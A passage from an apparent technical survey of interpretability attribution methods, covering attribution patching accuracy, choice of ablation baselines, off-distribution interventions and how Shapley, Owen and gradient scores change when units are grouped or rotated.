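The first term contains the local curvature multiplied by a derivative that depends on the rest of the network, so the activation function's curvature alone can't predict the error. Still, the activation function probably causes much of the error for neurons. Kramár and colleagues note that patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same real effect, but in the table the median error of the gradient estimate falls from 35.2% to 4.3% when we measure the neuron afterwards. This is also a good reason to measure neurons after the activation function.

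Typical errors can be misleading, since most units have small effects. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For the first-order estimate, this error was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. The second-order correction reduced the error in 13 of them. The exception was the indirect object identification (IOI) task on Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Taking five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

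Factual recall was the hardest task. First-order errors ranged from 42% to 69%, and with five second-order steps they still ranged from 32% to 64%. Integrated gradients along each head's own path did about as well on the models where Zhang and Wang ran it. In theory, its estimate should approach the true patching effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M's IOI task, increasing the points from 10 to 35 raised the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%, so something other than curvature may cause part of the error.

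The second-order correction can still improve the estimates for individual heads. L4H11, an early head in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks seventh, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, and the correction raises its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed, though, and its rank correlation with real patching went from 0.568 to 0.567.

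The reliability score flags most bad estimates, but also many acceptable ones. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of the units, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large. A later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patches a small sample of units and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the other units.

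Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching (AP) with real patching on 100 IOI prompts. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rise in a perfect straight line with the true effects.

| Model | MLP outputs, AP | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AP | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
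| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
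| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP does better everywhere except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The largest gains are for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had already found that attribution patching was weak. But on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, RelP's correlation is only 0.55 to 0.62. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size, because a method that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

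These tests all used language models, but Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting it. They then patched the residual stream in the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the error in the model's predictions relative to a recorded demonstration.

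The effects estimated by attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the real effects of patching in one model, GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in the other, π0.5. When the instruction gave the wrong direction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect on π0.5 than for any other type of change, but the real effect was negative. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35.

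The wrong sign explains only a small part of the problem, since leaving out the directional changes raised the correlation only to 0.097. The models differ in several ways, and this comparison can't isolate which difference is responsible. Still, a successful check on one model is weak evidence about another, even when both perform the same tasks.

### When two gradient methods disagree

Real patching is often too slow to use as a check, so researchers may compare gradient methods with each other. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. On the same example, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

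They then built a circuit for each task by taking the 10% of units with the highest scores on each of 1,000 examples and keeping the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit had 100 units, they would share about 37. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

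The circuits would also lead to different accounts of how the models work. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the units in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Someone who used only EAP-IG might conclude that attention heads hardly matter for these tasks.

RelP and EAP-IG give different scores, so they can't both be accurate estimates of the same patching effect. We can't tell from the comparison which is wrong, and they may be estimating different things. Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the corrupted prompt, as we would to estimate the effect of denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients at points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Interaction between units could make the scores differ even if neither method had any approximation error.

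### Whether patching is the right target

We can check whether a gradient method matches patching by patching a sample of units, preferably including some with low scores. But a more accurate estimate of patching doesn't help if patching doesn't answer the question we care about. For example, even a perfect estimate of noising gives both inputs of the OR network a score of zero.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their tests, which treat the effect measured by noising as correct. When later units compensate for a patched one, that effect can be much smaller than the unit's direct contribution to the logits. Direct contributions are easy to compute for every unit, but they are zero for units at earlier positions, which affect the answer only through later units. If the tests used direct contributions instead, the heads that detect the repeated name in the IOI task would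 score zero.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a unit that patching measures correctly. Kramár and colleagues found a few units that had an effect only for a particular name. Such a unit gets a low average score, which is reasonable if we want to know how the model usually performs the task, but not if we want to explain its answer to one prompt.

Sometimes a gradient estimate is useful because it differs from the patching result. Nanda gives the example of backup heads, whose response to a patch can cancel out by the time the activation reaches its new value. A metric equal to 4x(1 − x), where x is a unit's activation, behaves like this. It is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so patching from one to the other has no effect, but its slope at x = 0 is 4. Attribution patching would therefore flag a unit that real patching would miss. Its estimate of 4 is wrong for the patch, but correctly shows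 that the metric responds to the unit.

A method called GIM deliberately departs from patching by changing the backward pass through the softmax. This change removes a self-repair effect that makes gradients understate a unit's importance. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM matched single-head patching significantly worse than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't consider this a failure because GIM is meant to find the connections that make up a circuit, which a method can do well without predicting the effect of patching each head by itself.

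## The baseline: what a part is compared with

For one unit, with everything else about the input unchanged, ablation, patching and integrated gradients all measure the difference from the first section, where z₁ is the unit's actual value and z₂ is its baseline:

effect = m(z₁) − m(z₂)

Using z₃ as the baseline gives m(z₁) − m(z₃) instead. The two scores differ by m(z₃) − m(z₂), which doesn't contain the actual value. This difference arises because the network responds differently to the two baselines, so measuring the unit more carefully can't remove it. Each score is the answer to a different *contrastive question*, one of the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is the baseline.

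Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution depends on the baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that calculating the contribution as the feature's weight times its value assumes a baseline of zero. If the baseline is the average input, a feature at its average value scores zero however large its weight is.

In the test networks, changing the baseline can change the scores considerably. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input a score of ½ in both networks. If we move the baseline to a = b = ½, the output of the OR network is already 1, so there is no change to explain and both inputs score 0. The output of the AND network rises from ¼ to 1, and each input scores ⅜. The two networks now get different scores because setting both inputs to ½ is enough for full output in the OR network but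 not in the AND network.

### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues used 80 runs of a climate model, 70 to train a small network and 10 to test it. The network's input is a map of the average temperature at 10,512 points in one year of one run. It predicts the global average temperature for that year across all 80 runs, so it has to ignore the random variation in any single run. For one run's map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction using integrated gradients with four different baselines.

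| Baseline map | Network's output | Sum of the scores | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4 | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

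The scores in the first row explain why the Earth is not at freezing point, and much of the attribution goes to the tropics because they are warm. The scores in the second row explain why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a lot in the second row but little in the first. The 2025 map also contains a strong El Niño–type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the scores there are small, which suggests that the network has learned to treat the pattern as random variation.

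Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, produced almost the same four maps. If the researchers had used a different baseline for each method, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between the methods.

That mistake is easy to make because some methods have a baseline that the user never sees. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient × input and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) implicitly compare the input with zero. The meaning of zero depends on the data's units and preprocessing. For temperatures, it is the freezing point of water in Celsius, absolute zero in kelvin, and the average if the average has been subtracted from the data.

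Higgs and colleagues also tested whether methods with different baselines estimate the same quantity. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three simple equations with chaotic solutions, and used the equations to calculate what each type of method should find. The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients, methods with a hidden baseline, and methods with an explicit one. Each group agreed best with the reference calculated for its own type. The correlation between plain gradients and the hidden-baseline methods was close to zero when the researchers included the signs of the scores.

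### What each replacement removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a unit's activation into its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. This split is useful because the usual baselines differ in which of these they remove.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The average and the deviation | Nothing |
| Mean | The deviation | The average |
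| Value from a random other input | The value for this input | A realistic value, with information about the wrong input |
| Value from a matched prompt | Whatever differs between the prompts | Everything the prompts share |
| Optimised constant | All information about this input | The constant that does least damage |

Zero and mean ablation give similar results when a unit's average activation is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on grammar tasks. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were tiny, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Zero is not a neutral baseline for most units, because later layers are adapted to the unit's usual output.

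One problem with the mean as a baseline is that the neuron may never take that value. For example, a neuron that is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0.

Replacing a unit's value with its value on another input uses a value the unit really takes, but it introduces misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current input. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or disrupt its computation by contradicting the information in other units. If we only want to measure how much a unit's information matters, spoofing makes the estimate too high.

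A matched prompt reduces the contradictions because it shares most of its words with the original. But for many behaviours, nobody knows how to write such prompts. The replacement also depends on the original input, so it may still contain useful information about that input.

Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the unit's activation with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the unit set to a, original output)

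where L measures how far the two outputs differ and the average runs over the inputs for a task. They prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input gives a smaller average loss. The proof is short. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from some set of constants. The expected loss from a random draw is an average of the losses from the individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

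Li and Janson tested this on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. All four replacements remove the same information, so they attribute the extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing, which would account for almost nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation.

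Optimal ablation also ranked components much as matched prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, so it is a good substitute when matched prompts aren't available. But it requires an optimisation for each component and each task, and it measures only how well the network could do without information from that component. It doesn't explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", which a prompt that swaps the names tests more directly.

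### Twelve neurons that passed the usual tests

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how zero ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The metric was the margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one.

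Yavuz measured the effect of zeroing each neuron in two layers at the last token of the prompt. He then chose 12 neurons, the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

The group also passed several stricter tests. Yavuz zeroed all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, with no pair interacting noticeably. The subsets' effects on the original questions and on rephrased versions had a rank correlation of at least 0.96. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%. These results could be taken as evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

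Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions. The margin changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and rose by 1% when it had the opposite one. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions also had no effect.

This is because the neurons have nearly the same values on every question. Their median activation had a magnitude of 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions was only 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed a typical neuron's activation about 20 times as much as swapping in its value from another question. If the margin changed in proportion to the activations, a swap would change it by about 1%, roughly what Yavuz found. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that later layers rely on, and there is no evidence that it removed any information about Paris.

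The way he selected the neurons made this more likely. The gradient estimate for zero ablation is the activation multiplied by the gradient, so a neuron with a large constant activation can rank highly even if it never varies. The control with random neurons couldn't reveal the problem, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than random ones, not what they matter for.

The neurons may still do something important. Their signal could reflect something that all the prompts share, such as the two-option format, and inputs of a different kind might change it. Yavuz tested only one small model and only the last token in this experiment. In a second experiment, on questions that require two facts, values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros. Those neurons did depend on the question, so swapping in other values does not always have a small effect.

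Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found the same contrast inside a single image model, DINOv3. Its *register tokens* are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Zeroing them lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with averages, matched random noise or registers from other images left it at 62.0% or 62.1%. Classification therefore depends on the registers holding plausible values, but those values don't have to come from the image being classified. Replacing the token that summarises the whole image with either zeros or an average lowered accuracy to 0.1%, which shows that this token's contents are specific to the image.

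The choice of baseline can matter even more when researchers replace all but a few components. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when they were replaced with values from other inputs.

### Baselines in tests of attribution methods

Researchers often compare attribution methods with a *deletion test*. They replace pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and measure how quickly the model's output falls. In the *insertion test*, they start from an image that contains only the baseline, restore the pixels in the same order, and measure how quickly the output rises. Both tests need a replacement value, so they have baselines of their own.

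In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using the image classifier ResNet50 and over 2,000 images. They varied only what replaced the deleted parts of each image, such as a single colour, random noise or a local average. The ranking of the methods changed substantially, so someone could make a favoured method look better by choosing the right replacement.

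Picard and colleagues trace the problem to linear models, such as the investment example from the first section. Deleting an investment by setting it to zero has a larger effect for the first investment ($105,000 against $10,000), but adding random noise of up to a dollar has a larger effect for the second (up to $10 against $1.05). They prove that the zero version of the deletion test favours gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion, while the noise version favours plain gradients. The test therefore favours methods whose definition of removal matches the one it uses.

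The ranking from insertion tests was much more stable, but for a bad reason. Most of a method's insertion score comes from the early steps, when the image is still mostly baseline and looks unlike anything in the training data. A method scores well if it quickly makes the image look normal, whichever baseline is used.

The choice of replacement also affects how methods compare inside language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluated methods first by patching in values from another prompt and then by setting units to zero. Some gradient methods that did well in the patching test did much worse with zeros. When a paper reports that one method is more faithful than another, we therefore need to know which replacement it used and whether that replacement fits our purpose.

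### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

Many researchers treat dependence on the baseline as a problem. *FRInGe* (2026) describes choosing a baseline as a recurring practical difficulty for integrated gradients, because different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. A popular response is to average the scores over many baselines, such as random examples from the training data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) counts insensitivity to the baseline as a merit. On a measure that combines insertion and deletion, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's new method, which follows a different path from baseline to image, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

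Sarpong and Commey argue, by contrast, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that scores have meaning only relative to them, so papers should report the baseline along with the scores. Mamalakis and colleagues go further and treat dependence on the baseline as useful, because it lets scientists ask several questions about one network.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that a score without a baseline is meaningless, but they think there is a natural choice, and recommend an input of all zeros. We measure a car's speed relative to the ground without having to say so, and they think we likewise describe an image relative to a completely black one.

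A black image is a convenient baseline, but it has two weaknesses. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. A black image is also not neutral for the network. Cui and Fan show that an object detector still reports objects when its input is completely black.

Averaging over baselines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to decide which baselines to include. It can also hide results that are clear for each baseline separately. If we averaged the climate scores for the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 baselines, the total would be (1.3 − 2.6)/2, or −0.65. The Himalayas matter in both comparisons, but their scores would partly cancel because they are positive against the past and negative against the future.

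Whether sensitivity to the baseline is a defect depends on what the baselines stand for. Comparing with the past climate and comparing with the future climate are different questions, and a method that gave the same answer to both would be wrong. But someone who tries an all-zero image, an average colour and a blurred copy is usually asking only what would happen if this part of the image were missing. If the answers differ, the question was vague or some of the stand-ins are poor. A method whose answers vary little across baselines isn't necessarily better, since a method that ignored the baseline would show no variation at all.

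Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that classifiers need only one baseline, an input that contains no evidence for any class. This would settle the choice of baseline in many cases, but such an input is hard to find. Picard and colleagues found that their classifier confidently assigned a class to most of the baseline images they tried, and that the replacements that removed the most information tended to produce the strangest images. They instead optimised an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer were zero. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but it defines "no information" by one layer of one network, and using zero activations as the baseline is itself a choice.

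### States that the network never reaches

A baseline that suits the question can still put the network in a state that no real input produces, as we saw with patches that replace only some coordinates of an activation.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless unusual activations from *pernicious* ones. An activation is harmless for most purposes if its unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It is pernicious if it switches on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention.

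The paper's example has three neurons that read a list of four numbers:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network predicts class A if the sum of the three is positive. To turn a class B activation into class A, a researcher adds the average class A activation minus the average class B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum |
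|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention appears to succeed, and a real class A activation also produces a sum of 0.5. But here the whole sum comes from n₃, which is inactive in every natural activation, so we learn nothing from the experiment about how the network normally recognises class A.

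The proposed remedy adds a penalty, called the *counterfactual latent loss*, to the training of *distributed alignment search*. This method learns which directions in an activation carry a chosen variable, then patches only those directions. For each patch, the researchers average the natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patch is meant to create, and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty cut a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

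According to the paper, the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. The average can also be a poor target. In the example above, the two class A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The sum for this average is 0, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

Some researchers now check how far their interventions move the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations stayed within the normal range of variation in both direction and length. Such a result helps rule out gross damage, but it is weak evidence against hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models so they would know which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance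 did worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions had used a planted pathway, because those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

Liu and Chen's own test instead forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on normal inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions of each standard type depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and none of the ordinary activation patches did. This supports patching with values from real prompts. They didn't test zero ablation, which is more likely to produce abnormal states.

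The test also caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Optimised replacements need particular care. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with easily visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches for the value that works best, and its definition doesn't require that value to stay within the unit's normal range.

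## Merging, splitting and rotating the units

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* defines a large family of attribution methods by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results. It takes the features as given, but dividing a function's inputs differently can change the scores even if the metric, baseline and method stay the same.

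### Splitting one unit into two

Consider the network

y = min(1, a + b₁ + b₂)

where all three inputs are 1 and their baseline is 0. Any one of them is enough to bring y to 1. In the Shapley value, whichever input comes first gets the whole change, so each scores ⅓. But b₁ and b₂ might be two parts of something we usually treat as one, such as two sentences in the same document. If we switch them on and off together, there are only two units, and a scores ½, although neither a nor the function has changed.

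Integrated gradients gives *a* the same score whether we list the other two inputs separately or together. All the inputs rise together from 0 to 1, and *y* reaches its maximum a third of the way along. The derivative with respect to *a* is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so *a* scores ⅓. The other two score ⅔ in total in both cases.

With three units, merging b₁ and b₂ changes the Shapley value of a only if there is a *three-way interaction*. Writing v for the output when the listed units are on, this is

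v(a, b₁, b₂) − v(a, b₁) − v(a, b₂) − v(b₁, b₂) + v(a) + v(b₁) + v(b₂) − v(none)

which is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1 here. The Shapley value divides this interaction equally among the units that take part in it. Each gets ⅓ of it when there are three units and ½ when there are two, which accounts for the whole change in a's score. Interactions between pairs are not enough. For ab₁ + ab₂, a scores 1 whether or not we merge the other two.

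The effect matters when people are paid according to these scores. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study markets where several owners supply training data and each owner counts as one unit. An owner can then earn more by splitting the data among shell companies. In the example above, the owner of b₁ and b₂ gets ½ as one company and ⅔ as two. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if

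U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the average performance of a model trained on s examples. For y, with s = 0, the left side is again 1 − 3 + 3 − 0. They link this condition to the way a model's performance levels off as it gets more data of the same kind.

The proposed remedy is an axiom that a group's score must not depend on how the other groups are divided. The only method that satisfies both this axiom and group versions of the usual Shapley axioms is to compute each example's Shapley value and add up the values in each group. Owners then gain nothing by splitting their data among shell companies, provided everyone agrees on the smallest unit. An owner who can duplicate examples, or cut one in two, can still change the result. Inside a neural network, it is even less clear what the smallest unit should be.

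Redundant features cause a similar problem. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with features A and B, plus a third feature C that is always equal to B. They use a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features with values that are consistent with the known ones, so knowing B also reveals C. The score of A is then

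with C as a unit: ⅓ × (effect of A when B is unknown) + ⅔ × (effect of A when B is known)

without C: ½ × (effect of A when B is unknown) + ½ × (effect of A when B is known)

The model makes the same predictions on all realistic data in both cases. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking feature that perfectly tracks it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers because only one counts C. Someone could also exploit this dependence deliberately. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that changing how a feature is prepared can hide a protected feature's importance while barely affecting the predictions.

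### Declaring a grouping: the Owen value

We may want to treat b₁ and b₂ as a group but still score them separately. The *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, does this by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group come one after another. In the example, the possible orders are

- a, b₁, b₂
- a, b₂, b₁
- b₁, b₂, a
- b₂, b₁, a

The first unit in each order gets the whole change, so a scores ½ and the other two score ¼ each.

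Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give the general formula. In slightly different notation, it is

score of i = sum over R and T of [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(R, T and i) − v(R and T) ]

Here m is the number of groups and g is the size of i's group. R is any set of r other groups, each switched on as a whole, and T is any set of t other members of i's group. The formula applies the Shapley weights twice, first between groups and then within i's group.

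The Owen values of the features in a group always add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single unit, whereas the features' ordinary Shapley values don't always do so. The Owen value also needs less computation. With 100 features in ten groups of ten, the number of combinations for one feature is on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

A method can group units even when the user specifies no groups. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer, so its scores can depend on the order in which a network combines its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for the product x₁x₂x₃ when every input is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. These are the Owen values for two different groupings, although both networks compute the same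 function and the Shapley value of the function as a whole gives each input ⅓.

### Rotating the axes

We can also describe the same inputs with different numbers. For the two test networks, let

s = a + b and d = a − b

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale and the sign of d. The OR network becomes y = min(1, s), and the AND network becomes y = (s² − d²)/4. From the baseline to the actual values, s goes from 0 to 2, and d is 0 at both ends.

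| Method | OR: a, b | OR: s, d | AND: a, b | AND: s, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Denoising | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times change, at the actual values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the new coordinates, noising and denoising both attribute the whole change in output to s in both networks. The scores no longer show the interaction that distinguished OR from AND, because that interaction was specifically between a and b. In any network, we could give one axis the entire score by pointing it from the baseline to the actual values, but we would learn only that changing the whole input changes the output.

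Rotation can also make large scores vanish. For y = a − b, the scores of a and b are 1 and −1. In the new coordinates, y = d, and d hasn't changed, so both scores are 0. The network therefore has two strong contributions that cancel when measured in the original units, and none when measured in the new ones.

The total gradient score of a block of coordinates doesn't depend on the axes. Let δ be the vector of changes in the block and g the gradient, so that the block's score is gᵀδ. If an invertible matrix R converts the old coordinates to new ones, the change becomes Rδ and, by the chain rule, the gradient becomes (R⁻¹)ᵀg. Their product is

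gᵀR⁻¹Rδ = gᵀδ

In the last row of the table, for example, the AND network's 1 + 1 becomes 2 + 0. This is also why attribution patching gives a whole attention head the same score whatever axes we use for its output. The result also holds for integrated gradients, because a straight path stays straight after a linear change of coordinates.

Adding up the Shapley values of the coordinates in a block doesn't have this property. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring, where the model is

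σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The inputs are the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and income. Their values are 0, 40 and 20, with a baseline of zero. Either of the last two is enough to bring the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so the late payments score ½. But the lender could equally well record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, which are 40 and 40. Now there are three numbers that are each sufficient, and the late payments score ⅔. Integrated gradients gives them 0.8 in both cases.

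Integrated gradients does give different scores if the change of coordinates is nonlinear. For instance, analysts often replace a company's earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets. A straight path in assets and the ratio is a curve in assets and earnings, and in another of Chen and colleagues' examples this lowers the pair's score from 0.58 to 0.49. Treating the pair as a single unit in the Shapley value avoids the problem, because both features are then either at their baselines or at their actual values, whichever coordinates we use.

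### Merging under ablation

With ablation, noising a in min(1, a + b₁ + b₂) has no effect however we group the other inputs, since they all stay in place. But ablation has a different weakness, because we can't calculate a merged unit's score from the scores of its parts and so need a new experiment for every new grouping. As we saw, noising both inputs has an effect of 1 in either test network, although each input alone scores 0 in OR and 1 in AND.

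| Method | Regrouping other units leaves the score unchanged | A merged unit scores the sum of its parts | Rotating the axes inside a block leaves its total unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation or patching of the whole block | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient times change, integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, block as one unit | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley values of the coordinates, added up | Yes | Yes | No |
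| Owen value, block as a declared group | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods keeps the scores of single coordinates fixed under rotation.

Gradient methods pass all three tests in the table, but their scores can still be unreasonable. Gradient times change still gives the OR inputs 0. Integrated gradients can give features a lower score when they indicate more risk, as Chen and colleagues show with a second credit model, σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where x₁ and x₂ again count late payments. Suppose three payments go from slightly late to very late, which changes the inputs from (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2). The client is now a greater risk, but the late payments' combined score falls from 1.8 to 1.5. The late payments now outweigh x₃ by more, so x₃'s negative score shrinks. Because the output was already close to 1 and can hardly rise, the late payments' positive score has to shrink too. The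 Shapley value gives the late payments a score of 1 both times if it treats them as a single unit. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend group scores for features that describe the same thing.

### Finding the groups from the function

Instead of declaring groups, we could look for them in the function. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, put inputs in the same group if their effects don't add up. For two sets of inputs, X and Y, the test is whether

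v(X and Y) − v(Y) ≠ v(X)

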